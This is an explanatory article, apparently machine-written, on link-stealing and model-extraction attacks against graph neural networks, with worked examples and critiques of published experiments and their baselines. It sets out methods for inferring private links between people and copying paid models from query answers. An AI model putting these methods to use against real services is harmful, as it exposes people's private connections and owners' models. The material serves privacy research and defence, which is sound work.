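# Inferring graph edges and model architecture from a model's outputs

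## What a model's answers can reveal about a graph or a network

Inferring graph edges and model architecture from a model's outputs means working out unpublished facts about a machine-learning model, or the data behind it, using only its answers to queries. Many companies sell access to their models over the internet and charge for each query. Customers never see the code, the training data or the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Researchers call this black-box access and have shown that it can reveal private links between people, the number of layers in a network and, in some cases, the network's weights.

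### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. People and their friendships form a graph, as do scientific papers and the citations between them. An adjacency matrix represents a graph as a table with one row and one column per node, with a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 where they are not. For four nodes in a line, 1-2-3-4, the rows are 0100, 1010, 0101 and 0010. Each node usually also has features, a list of numbers that describe, for example, a user's activity or the words in a paper.

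A graph neural network (GNN) computes each node's output from the features of that node and the nodes around it. It does this by message passing. In each layer, every node combines its neighbours' current values with its own. In the simplest version, set out in *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025), the network takes the plain average of the values of the node and all its neighbours, then applies weights learned in training and a simple nonlinear function.

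In this example of averaging on the four-node path, the nodes start with the values 12, 0, 6 and 0, in order, and the learned weights are left out. Node 1 has one neighbour, so its new value is (12 + 0)/2 = 6. Node 2 has two neighbours, so its new value is (12 + 0 + 6)/3 = 6. The last column repeats the calculation with node 1 starting at 18 instead of 12.

| Node | Start | After one layer | After one layer, if node 1 starts at 18 |
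|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The values of every linked pair have moved closer together. The gaps along the path were 12, 6 and 6, and they are now 0, 4 and 1. Nodes 2 and 4, which are not linked, started out equal and ended 3 apart. Raising node 1 changed the results for nodes 1 and 2 only. With a second layer, it would also change node 3's value from 3.67 to 4.33, but it would still not affect node 4. The outputs therefore contain some information about the edges, and an outsider can look for it by comparing the answers for two nodes, or by altering one node's features and seeing which nodes' answers change.

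The best-known GNN is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, define by the rule

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is the table of node values at layer $l$, starting with the features. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with 1s added down the diagonal, so that each node's sum includes its own value, and $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix holding each node's neighbour count plus one. $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. The product in the middle replaces the plain average with a weighted sum, in which node v's value is multiplied by 1/√(d<sub>u</sub>d<sub>v</sub>) before it is added to node u's sum, where d is the neighbour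 count plus one. On the path this gives 6, 6.9, 2 and 2.4, compared with 6, 6, 2 and 3 from plain averaging. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), which introduced a popular GNN called GraphSAGE, describes averaging as nearly equivalent to the GCN rule. The average is enough to follow the later experiments.

Whether averaging helps a model depends on whether linked nodes tend to be alike (homophily) or different (heterophily). A common measure is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. If nodes 1 and 2 on the path are red and nodes 3 and 4 are blue, two of the three edges match and the score is 0.67. For Cora, a widely studied graph of 2,708 scientific papers in seven subject classes, the score is 0.81, according to Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *GraphIP-Bench*, a benchmark for copying GNNs. Fraud graphs tend toward heterophily because fraudsters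 connect to legitimate accounts as camouflage. Averaging then blends nodes that the model should keep apart, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains. But a low score alone does not establish heterophily. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) points out that the score depends on how many classes there are and how balanced they are; with seven equally common classes, edges placed at random would score about 0.14.

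### What comes back from a query

How much an outsider can infer depends first on how much detail the service includes in each answer. The table lists the forms an answer can take, from most to least detailed, for one node and three possible classes.

| Form of answer | Example | Lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding: the vector the network computes before its final answer | 0.8, −1.3, 0.4, 2.1, … | |
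| Logits: raw scores for each class | 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 | Whatever in the embedding does not affect the scores |
| Posterior: the list of class probabilities | 0.659, 0.242, 0.099 | The overall level: logits of 5.0, 4.0 and 3.1 give the same posterior |
| Rounded posterior | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Small differences between nodes |
| Hard label: the winning class only | Class 1 | How close the other classes came |

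The softmax function converts logits to a posterior by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Real services also offer in-between forms, such as the scores of only the top few classes.

Studies differ in the form of answer they assume a model returns, and their results do not transfer automatically from one form to another. Link stealing is inferring from a model's answers whether two given nodes are linked in the private graph. In the first study of it, *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, He, Jia and colleagues (2020) give the outsider full posteriors, meaning a probability for every class. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) allow only hard labels, on the grounds that deployed services most commonly return these. An attack that needs precise probabilities does not work against a service that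 returns only labels.

What a query may contain also matters. In the transductive setting, the model works on the one fixed graph it was trained on, and the outsider names a node and gets its prediction. In the inductive setting, the model accepts new nodes or whole new graphs. Amazon's graph database Neptune supports both, according to AWS's *Making predictions based on evolving graph data*. It can look up predictions computed at training time, or it can fetch the relevant part of the current graph and run the model live, which is slower and off by default.

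Inductive services differ in who supplies the edges. In some, the querier sends only features and the service adds edges from its private records, so every query involves private edges that an attacker could try to infer. In others, the querier submits a graph with its edges included. Papers are not always careful about this distinction. *Dagger* (2026) criticises earlier work on copying GNNs because the published code gives the outsider access to the full graph at query time, while the papers describe a restricted black-box setting. If this is right, the reported success rates are too high for an outsider who has only query access.

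Some outsiders have a shadow dataset, a separate graph whose features and edges they can see in full. They train a model on it, learn how that model's answers differ between linked and unlinked pairs of nodes, and use those differences to infer links in the target graph. The two graphs can come from different fields. He and colleagues, for example, consider a chemical graph as the shadow for a citation graph.

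### What an outsider may be after

An attacker may try to infer the edges of the data graph. *LinkTeller* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) describes an international internet company with two divisions. One holds records of which users interact with each other, and the other holds data on how users behave and wants better predictions about them. Privacy concerns prevent the first division from sharing its records, so it trains a GNN on both kinds of data and lets the second query the model with the features of new users. The second division never receives the edges but may be able to reconstruct them from the predictions. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone planning a cyberattack who wants the layout of all or part of a computer network. The usual formal protection is edge differential privacy,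 which guarantees that adding or removing one edge changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor, apart from a small allowed failure probability.

The second target is the model's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, how wide each one is and how they are connected. The architecture can also be drawn as a graph, with the network's units as nodes, but this graph is unrelated to the one in the data, and a model's answers can reveal one without revealing the other. Typically, a company sells predictions and a competitor buys them to infer the model's design. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) observes that finding a good architecture and training recipe often costs more than training the final model. A competitor who can infer the design from purchased predictions avoids the expense of that search.

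A model's answers alone can't fully determine its weights, the numbers that training sets. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves every answer unchanged. So does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. "Recovering the weights" therefore means finding weights that match the model's except for changes like these.

An outsider may also want only a model that gives the same answers as the target, without learning what is inside the target. The standard method is to train a copy, called a surrogate, on the target's answers. Model extraction means recovering a model's behaviour, architecture or weights from its answers to queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats copying behaviour as the most basic of these goals and recovering exact weights as a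 more sophisticated one. All of them must be achieved within a query budget, the number of queries the outsider is allowed to send or can afford.

### How to score an inference

For an attack that infers edges, precision is the share of the pairs flagged as linked that really are linked, and recall is the share of the real links that the attack flags. Both depend on the attacker's threshold for flagging a pair. Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

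A test for edges can have a high AUC and still produce a very poor list of edges. Cora has 2,708 nodes, which make 3,665,278 possible pairs. *GraphIP-Bench* counts 5,278 of these as edges (Kipf and Welling list 5,429 citation links, an older figure), which leaves 3,660,000 unlinked pairs. A test that catches 95% of the edges and wrongly flags 1% of the unlinked pairs has an AUC of 0.97. The table shows its score on a balanced sample, with as many unlinked pairs as linked ones, and on the whole graph.

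| | Balanced sample | All pairs in Cora |
|---|---|---|
| Linked pairs | 5,278 | 5,278 |
| Unlinked pairs | 5,278 | 3,660,000 |
| Edges correctly flagged | 5,014 | 5,014 |
| False alarms | 53 | 36,600 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 99% | 12% |
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.97 |

To reach even 50% precision at the same recall, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 730 unlinked pairs as linked.

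He and colleagues evaluate on balanced samples of this kind, and defend AUC as insensitive to the imbalance between linked and unlinked pairs. *How Feasible is Augmenting Fake Nodes with Learnable Features as a Counter-strategy* (2025), a paper on defences, gives the same reason for using it. The claim is correct, but this insensitivity means that AUC can hide errors. In the table, it stays at 0.97 while the list of supposed edges goes from nearly all right to mostly wrong. Mattos, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction*, make this argument about link prediction in general, where the aim is to guess missing links. They add that most randomly chosen unlinked pairs are easy to classify because the two nodes are in different communities. A small random sample contains few of the hard cases, which are unlinked pairs within the same community.

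A very simple rule, which flags two papers as linked whenever they are in the same class, shows how easy the easy pairs are. If Cora's seven classes were equal in size, the rule would catch 81% of the edges, because that is the share of edges that join papers in the same class (the graph's homophily). It would also flag about 14% of the unlinked pairs, giving an AUC of 0.83 but a precision of only 0.8%. The real classes are unequal, which makes the rule slightly worse. An AUC in the low 0.8s on a homophilic graph may therefore mean that the attacker has found the classes but learned very little about individual edges.

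AUC is still useful for somebody who already suspects that two particular people are linked and thinks the odds are about even, because the balanced sample roughly matches that situation. And 12% precision is still about 84 times better than picking pairs at random, so the test reveals a lot about Cora's edges, though not enough to reconstruct the graph.

The main measure of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of test inputs on which it gives the same answer as the target. Accuracy is the share on which its answer is correct. If the target is right on 80% of inputs, a surrogate that copies every answer, including the mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 80% accuracy. Another surrogate with 80% accuracy could have fidelity as low as 60% if it is wrong on different inputs. Fidelity also depends on base rates. If a fraud detector labels 90% of inputs "legitimate", a surrogate that always gives that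 label has 90% fidelity but is useless because it never flags fraud.

Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of an image classifier on a fixed set of its answers, varying only the random choices made in training. The copies agreed with one another on about 93% of ordinary test images but on about 60% of inputs made of random noise.

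## Experiments that compare the answers for two nodes

The simplest way to infer a link is to query the model about two nodes, measure the distance between their posteriors and guess that the nodes are linked if the distance is small. This relies on message passing, which tends to make the posteriors of linked nodes more similar. The first link-stealing attacks, by He and colleagues, were based on this method.

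Unlinked nodes can also have similar answers. Suppose two people have identical features and their only friend is the same third person. A GCN gives these two unlinked people exactly the same posterior. Unlinked nodes that share neighbours are therefore a regular source of false positives.

### Measuring the distance

He et al. tried eight distance measures. The table applies them to three invented posteriors: A is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), B is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and C is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7).

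| Measure | How it works | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | Add up the absolute differences | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Euclidean | Square root of the sum of squared differences | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Squared Euclidean | The same without the square root | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Chebyshev | The largest single difference | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Bray-Curtis | Manhattan distance divided by the total of all entries | 0.10 | 0.60 |
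| Canberra | Divide each difference by the sum of the two entries, then add up | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| Cosine | 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | Cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean | 0.03 | 1.74 |

All eight measures put A closer to B than to C, and some are redundant. The Bray-Curtis distance is always half the Manhattan distance because the entries of a posterior add up to 1, and squaring the Euclidean distance never changes the order of the pairs. AUC depends only on that order, so the eight measures can give at most six different AUC scores.

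The attacked model was a two-layer GCN, trained on the labels of 10% of the nodes in each of three citation graphs and five chemical graphs. Correlation distance worked best on every graph, and cosine distance came second. On the citation graph CiteSeer, they reached AUCs of 0.959 and 0.946, while Canberra distance, the worst of the eight distances, reached 0.801. Canberra distance probably does worse because it gives too much weight to classes to which the model assigns very low probabilities. If two nodes have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003 for an unlikely class, that class adds 0.5 to the distance, while probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the leading class add only 0.4.

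Results varied widely between graphs. With correlation distance, the AUC was 0.929 on Cora and 0.874 on PubMed, both citation graphs, but it ranged from 0.630 to 0.867 on the chemical graphs.

An attacker also needs a threshold. He et al. used a clustering algorithm to divide the pairs into a close group and a distant group, then guessed that every close pair was linked. On CiteSeer this found 99% of the links with 79% precision. But these figures come from a balanced sample of linked and unlinked pairs, and they imply that the method flags about 27% of unlinked pairs. CiteSeer's 3,327 nodes form about 5.5 million pairs, of which fewer than 5,000 are linked. Applying the same rule to all of them would raise about 1.5 million false alarms and reduce precision to about 0.3%. On ENZYMES, the hardest of the chemical graphs, the clustering failed even on the balanced sample because it flagged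 practically every pair.

### What background knowledge adds

An attacker may also have the nodes' features, part of the private graph, or a shadow dataset. There are eight possible combinations of these, including none, and He and colleagues designed an attack for each. The table shows their results on CiteSeer. For attacks that use a shadow dataset, it gives the result for the shadow dataset that worked best.

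| What the attacker has besides posteriors | AUC on CiteSeer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.959 |
| Features | 0.959 (0.878 from the features alone) |
| Shadow dataset | 0.965 |
| Features and shadow dataset | 0.969 |
| Part of the graph | 0.973 |
| Part of the graph and shadow dataset | 0.967 |
| Features and part of the graph | 0.981 |
| All three | 0.977 |

On this graph, an attacker with only the model's posteriors scores 0.959, and one who also has all the background knowledge scores 0.977, so the background knowledge adds little. The paper's summary instead compares 0.977 with 0.878, the score of an attacker with only features.

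An attacker who knows some links, in the target graph or in a shadow dataset, can train a small neural network to classify pairs of nodes instead of choosing one distance and a threshold. The network receives all eight distances and features based on the entropy of each node's posterior, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is low when one class dominates and high when the probabilities are spread out. The attacker combines the two entropies by taking their average, product, absolute difference and squared difference, because these don't depend on the order of the nodes.

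If the known links come from the target graph, the attacker can also apply the same four operations to the posteriors, class by class. The resulting values were the most useful inputs, probably because they let the network learn patterns that a distance doesn't capture, such as nodes of one class usually linking to nodes of a particular other class. The effect was largest on the chemical graphs, including AIDS, where the AUC rose from 0.691 to 0.961.

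Attacks that use a shadow dataset cannot use these inputs. A model for Cora returns seven probabilities and a model for CiteSeer returns six, so a network trained on one cannot take the other's posteriors as input class by class. The missing inputs are why attacks with all three kinds of knowledge scored slightly lower than attacks with two. An attacker with all three could ignore the shadow dataset. Shadow datasets worked better when they came from the same field as the target. The attack on CiteSeer reached 0.965 with Cora as the shadow dataset and 0.801 with AIDS.

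An attacker who knows "part of the graph" here knows half of all the edges, which is a generous assumption. He and colleagues report that most of their attacks beat a conventional link predictor, which counts the neighbours two nodes share in the known part. This is a weak baseline, because a shared neighbour is visible only if the attacker knows both of the edges that lead to it. With half the edges missing, about three quarters of shared neighbours disappear.

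### Models that accept new nodes

In these experiments the attacker named a node and the model computed its answer from the full private graph, including the link the attacker wanted to infer. An inductive model that expects the querier to supply the edges doesn't use the private graph to answer. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a model still exposes links in its training graph. The attacker submitted each node once, either alone or with its known neighbours, but always without the link to be inferred. The attacker learned to classify pairs of nodes on a shadow dataset, which was a separate half of the same graph.

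The table shows AUCs on balanced samples when the attacker submits each node alone. Photo and CS are graphs of products that people bought together on Amazon, and LastFM is a social network.

| Graph | Features only | Posteriors only | Features and posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.748 | 0.859 | 0.876 |
| PubMed | 0.876 | 0.768 | 0.889 |
| DBLP | 0.692 | 0.781 | 0.834 |
| Photo | 0.813 | 0.877 | 0.892 |
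| CS | 0.821 | 0.817 | 0.869 |
| LastFM | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.883 |

The difference between the first and last columns measures how much the model's answers add for an attacker who already has the features. It ranges from 0.013 on PubMed to 0.142 on DBLP. An attacker who also knew each node's other neighbours gained less from the model. The best attacks with that knowledge beat the best method without posteriors by 0.065 on average.

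Even these gains may overstate how much information the model's outputs leak. On Cora, a baseline that used only the neighbours two nodes share scored 0.820, and adding the features lowered the score to 0.769. Extra information should not lower a well-trained classifier's score, so the version with features was probably overfitting, or learning chance patterns in its training data. A better classifier might have used the features more effectively and made the gains smaller.

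It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the private edges. When the attacker submits a node alone, the model has no neighbours to mix in, so its answer depends only on that node's features and the model's weights. The private edges can affect the answer only through their influence on those weights during training. The model mostly turns features into class probabilities, which are enough to improve the attacker's guesses because nodes of the same class link more often. A classifier trained on the same features and labels without any edges could do the same. Wu and colleagues trained such a classifier to show that their GNNs were more accurate (0.773 for one GNN on Cora, against 0.747), but they did not use its posteriors as a baseline for the attack.

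The attacker doesn't need to know much about the target model or its data. Shadow datasets from other fields gave similar results on most graphs, and so did shadow datasets a fifth of the original size. Choosing the wrong architecture for the shadow model mattered mainly on the denser graphs. On Photo, it cut the AUC of the posteriors-only attack from 0.877 to as low as 0.722.

### Attacks that use language models and diffusion models

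The nodes in a citation graph are papers with titles and abstracts, which most attacks reduce to word counts or ignore. Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Link Stealing Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, gave this text in full to Vicuna-7B, a small open language model from 2023. Each prompt contained the titles and abstracts of two papers, the two posteriors written as numbers, and a question asking whether the papers were linked. The model could not do the task at first, so they fine-tuned it on pairs they already knew to be linked or unlinked.

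In one version the attacker knows some of the links, for example 2,000 of them on Cora. (The paper calls this the white-box setting, although the attacker never sees the target model's weights.) The accuracies for this version, in percent, were:

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 80.5 | 77.8 | 83.7 | 81.1 |
| Posteriors only | 87.3 | 90.9 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
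| Features and posteriors | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.7 | 91.2 |
| Language model with text and posteriors | 90.3 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 97.5 |

The language model performed best on all four graphs, but the comparison doesn't include the same model given the text without the posteriors. Two abstracts on the same narrow problem are good evidence of a citation even without a GNN's outputs, so the table can't separate the contribution of the posteriors from that of the abstracts.

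For an attacker with no known links, Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model to judge whether two papers belonged to the same category, and then asked it whether they were linked, so the attack in effect assumes homophily. One practical advantage of the method is that a language model can read a list of probabilities of any length, so a single attack model can work across datasets with different numbers of classes.

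*DM4Steal* (Chen, Ma and Zheng, 2024) tries to reduce the false alarms caused by shared neighbours. The attacker first reconstructs the graph with an existing attack, then cleans up the reconstruction with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from examples. The diffusion model is trained on whatever graph data is available, and training on many real edge patterns should help it remove links that don't fit them. The paper reports an AUC about 1.12 times that of four earlier attacks across eight datasets. The attacker always has part of the target graph or a shadow dataset, so the result does not cover an attacker who has only the target model's answers.

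### How alike linked nodes are without the model

In homophilic graphs, linked nodes are alike even before a model processes them, and He and colleagues found evidence of this in their experiments. When the attacker had the features, they compared four signals: the distance between the posteriors, the distance between the raw features, the distance between the answers of a reference model trained on features without edges, and the difference between the first and third distances. The raw features did best on six of the eight graphs, so an attacker relying on a single signal would have done better on those graphs without using the target model.

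Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this more systematically in *Beyond Homophily*. They scored every pair of nodes by the inner product of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching entries), using the features, the hidden layers, the predictions and the true classes separately. The table gives the AUCs for a two-layer GCN on four of their nine graphs. USA is a network of airports with no node features, and Texas is a small heterophilic graph of web pages, in which only 13% of links join pages of the same class.

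| What the attacker compares | Cora | CiteSeer | USA | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.781 | 0.881 | none | 0.561 |
| Hidden layers | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.850 | 0.353 |
| Predictions | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.826 | 0.270 |
| True classes | 0.815 | 0.779 | 0.728 | 0.347 |

On Cora and CiteSeer, the GNN's predictions revealed less about the edges than either the raw features or the true classes did. Someone who already knew each paper's subject would not have needed the predictions, at least with this scoring method.

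The results depend heavily on the scoring method, however. He and colleagues also compared features with posteriors on CiteSeer and got the opposite order, with an AUC of 0.878 for the features and 0.959 for the posteriors. In the other study, the features scored almost the same (0.881), but the posteriors scored much lower (0.743). The number of unlinked pairs in each test can't explain this gap, because AUC does not depend on that number. Differences in how the models were trained may explain some of it. But the inner product is also a poor way to compare posteriors, because it rewards confidence as well as similarity. Two identical posteriors of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) score only 0.34, while (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) score 0.56. Correlation distance gives both pairs a distance of zero. The table's figures for predictions are therefore best read as a minimum, because a more careful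 attacker could infer edges more accurately from the same posteriors.

The AUC of 0.27 for Texas is worse than guessing because linked pages tend to get less similar predictions than unlinked ones. An attacker who knew this, perhaps from a handful of known links, could reverse the ranking and score 0.73. That is well above the 0.561 from the features, so the model's answers do add information about this graph's edges, although an attack that assumes homophily would miss it.

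Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurements with GPR-GNN, an architecture that learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance and so copes better with heterophily. On Cora, the AUC of the predictions fell from 0.712 to 0.5. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the predictions reveal nothing about the edges, but this one is probably an artefact. The GPR-GNN in their experiments classified 79% of Cora's papers correctly, and linked papers usually share a class. If the seven classes were equal in size and the errors were random, checking whether two predicted classes match would give an AUC of about 0.69. An AUC of exactly 0.5, which also turned up on two other graphs, can arise when every pair gets the same score. That could happen if the last step of the calculation, which maps each score to the range from 0 to 1, rounded all of them to 1.

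The airport network offers better evidence that a model's answers can reveal edges. Its nodes have no features, so differences between the model's answers come largely from the graph. The predictions score 0.826, compared with 0.728 for the true classes. But the answers may mostly reveal which airports are busy rather than which routes exist, since busy airports tend to have routes to each other.

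### The baseline a study needs

A high AUC shows that an attacker can guess links. To call this leakage from the model, a study has to show that the attacker could not have guessed them as well without access to the model. Zhou and colleagues express this leakage as the conditional mutual information $I(A; Z \mid X)$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix, $Z$ is what the model releases and $X$ is the features. It measures how much $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about the edges for somebody who already knows $X$. Nobody can compute it directly for a real graph, so a study has to approximate it by comparing attackers.

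The comparison should give both attackers the same background knowledge, whether features, classes or some links, and the same kind of classifier, but let only one of them query the model. A simple average of scores isn't good enough. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the feature scores with the prediction scores, the AUC on Cora stayed at 0.781. They suggest that the scores are on different scales, so the larger ones dominate the average. A trained classifier can adjust for this, as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, where adding posteriors to features raised the AUC on Cora from 0.748 to 0.876.

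Experiments should also include a baseline classifier trained on the same features and labels as the GNN but without edges. If its answers reveal links just as well, the information does not come from the private graph. The reference model of He and colleagues is such a baseline, but few later comparisons include one. The most direct test would be to retrain the GNN without a particular link and see whether the attacker's confidence in that link changes. Edge differential privacy is designed to limit roughly this kind of change.

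The right baseline depends on what the attacker knows. If the features are secret too, an attacker who has only the posteriors starts with no information and reaches an AUC of 0.959 on CiteSeer. The people whose links are exposed are harmed whether the model learned those links from edges or from features, but the difference should matter to the model's owner because the remedies differ. Adding noise to the edges does little good if the attacker is inferring feature similarity from the model's outputs.

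### Which links are most exposed

Average scores hide large differences in how easily individual links can be inferred. The most obvious difference is between links within a class and links across classes. Comparing the classes of two nodes finds only links within a class. According to Guan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to expect some links to be more vulnerable than others and designed an attack that treats groups of links separately.

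When Wu and colleagues replaced the full posteriors with only the winning class, the attack's AUC fell by at most 5.8% on DBLP and PubMed and hardly changed on the other four graphs. They note that the winning class usually had nearly all the probability, so the rest of the posterior added little. Hiding the scores may therefore not help a service's owner much. The result also suggests that a good part of these attacks consists of finding out which nodes share a class.

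Linked and unlinked pairs are harder to tell apart when their distances are similar. On PubMed, the overall AUC was 0.874, and He and colleagues also calculated it separately for narrow bands of correlation distance. It was 0.608 for distances below 0.01, 0.535 between 0.01 and 0.02, and below 0.5 beyond that. Some of this fall is inevitable, because a narrow band excludes the easy comparisons. But an attacker would list the closest pairs as suspected links, and the ranking within that list is not much better than chance.

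There is some evidence that the model's answers expose links that are hard to guess from the features. Wu and colleagues sorted the real links in the LastFM social network into ten groups by how similar the two users' features were. The features-only baseline did much worse on the least similar groups, while the attack using posteriors performed about the same across groups. Links that the attack finds and the baseline misses, which they call "surprising", were more common than average among the least similar pairs. This partly follows from the definition, since the baseline misses more of those links. The attack's steady performance across groups is stronger evidence. Having little in common with a secret contact may therefore hide the link less well than a user expects.

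### Embeddings

Some services return embeddings, which other programs can use for search or recommendation. An attacker can exploit the extra detail in embeddings with a more elaborate method. The attacker trains a decoder, which turns embeddings back into edges, on other graphs whose edges are visible, then applies it to the released embeddings. This requires suitable training graphs. Zhou and colleagues credit Duddu and colleagues (2020) and Chanpuriya and colleagues (2021) with showing that such decoders can recover a graph's structure from node embeddings alone.

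Their own measurements give a rough idea of how much the extra detail helps. With a GCN, the hidden layers scored slightly higher than the predictions on most graphs, for example 0.766 against 0.712 on Cora. With GPR-GNN, the difference was sometimes much larger. On Brazil, another airport network, the hidden layers scored 0.815 and the predictions 0.528.

Models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules, can release one embedding for the entire graph. Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked these models too, using a single embedding to infer basic statistics such as the numbers of nodes and edges, test whether a given smaller graph was part of the full graph, and reconstruct a candidate for the full graph. A model usually makes a graph embedding by adding or averaging the node embeddings, which discards the order of the nodes. A decoder may therefore recover the shape of a friendship network,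 but it cannot identify the person each node represents without other information.

### Reconstruction by an attacker who holds the weights

MC-GRA, the strongest attack in *Beyond Homophily*, needs more than black-box access. The attacker has the model's trained weights, can run the model on any graph, and usually has the features too. An insider or someone who has downloaded a published model could have this access, but a customer who pays for queries would not.

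With the weights, the attacker no longer has to compare nodes in pairs and can test a guess about the whole graph. MC-GRA starts with a link probability for every pair of nodes. It runs the model on a graph drawn from these probabilities, compares the results with those that the owner released, and adjusts the probabilities to improve the match. The attack repeats this 1,500 times. It maximises

$$\alpha_p \sum_{\ell} I\big(H_A^{(\ell)}; H_{\hat A}^{(\ell)}\big) + \alpha_o\, I\big(\hat Y_A; \hat Y_{\hat A}\big) + \alpha_s\, I\big(Y; \hat Y_{\hat A}\big) - \alpha_c\, R_c(\hat A)$$

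Here $A$ is the real graph and $\hat A$ is the guess. The first term compares the hidden layers $H$ that the two graphs produce, layer by layer. The second compares their predictions $\hat Y$, and the third compares the predictions from the guessed graph with the true classes $Y$. The attack drops any term for which the owner has released nothing. The last term penalises probabilities near 0.5, which pushes the probability for each pair towards 0 or 1. The $\alpha$s weight the terms. Since mutual information is too hard to compute here, the attack uses a simpler measure of how strongly two sets of vectors depend on each other.

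Features can also weaken this attack if they are informative enough for the model to produce nearly the right outputs on almost any graph, because a match is then weak evidence about the edges. MC-GRA adds random noise during the search to make this less likely. A variant for heterophilic graphs, MC-GRA+, also favours links between nodes with different predicted classes.

The table compares these attacks, which Zhou and colleagues report together, with simpler ones on a GCN. Cornell is another small heterophilic graph of web pages.

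| What the attacker uses | Cora | CiteSeer | Texas | Cornell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.781 | 0.881 | 0.561 | 0.626 |
| Features and classes, averaged | 0.849 | 0.907 | 0.414 | 0.529 |
| Features, classes and the weights | 0.896 | 0.918 | 0.763 | 0.646 |
| The same plus hidden layers and predictions | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.721 | 0.674 |

On the homophilic graphs, an attacker who has the features and classes scores nearly as well without the model as with it. Full access to the weights and every layer raises the score by 0.055 on Cora and 0.024 on CiteSeer, which are modest gains for an attacker who has practically everything except the edges.

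With a GCN, MC-GRA's largest relative improvement is on Cornell, where it raises the AUC by 105.5%, from 0.328 to 0.674. The baseline is a simple average of features, hidden layers, predictions and classes, and reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.672. Knowing that linked pages tend to differ is therefore enough to get nearly all of the reported gain on this graph. On Texas, the reversed predictions similarly have an AUC of 0.73, about the same as the full attack.

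The results with GPR-GNN are more convincing. Using the features, hidden layers and weights, the attack reached 0.843 on Cornell, while averaging the feature and hidden-layer scores gave 0.562, and reversing that ranking would lower the score. On Texas, the attack reached 0.844, compared with 0.734 for the average. However, both graphs have fewer than 200 nodes, and the attack needs more computation as the number of pairs grows. For larger graphs, Zhou and colleagues suggest searching only among likely links, such as those between each node and its nearest neighbours.

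## Experiments that change one input and watch which answers move

Two nodes with similar outputs may be linked or merely alike. An attacker who can alter node A's features has a better test, which is to change them and check whether the output for node B changes. A GNN carries information between nodes only along edges, so a change at B shows that edges connect it to A. Shared features or a shared class can't produce this effect on their own.

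### How far a change travels

Each of a GNN's L layers passes values one step along the edges, so a change at one node can reach only nodes within L steps.

In a model with two layers of plain averaging on the path 1-2-3-4, raising node 1's feature by 1 raises node 1's first-layer output by 1/2 and node 2's by 1/3. In the second layer, node 2 averages itself with nodes 1 and 3, so it rises by (1/2 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 5/18. Node 3 rises by (1/3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/9. Node 4 doesn't move, because the change had not reached node 3 by the end of the first layer. The table repeats the calculation for every node.

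| Node raised by 1 | Change in node 1 | Change in node 2 | Change in node 3 | Change in node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Linked pairs score at least 0.22 and unlinked pairs at most 0.17, so a threshold of 0.2 recovers all three edges with no false positives. The test also works where similarity fails, on two unlinked people with identical features and the same single friend. Raising one person's input by 1 moves the friend's answer by 0.28 and the other person's by only 0.17.

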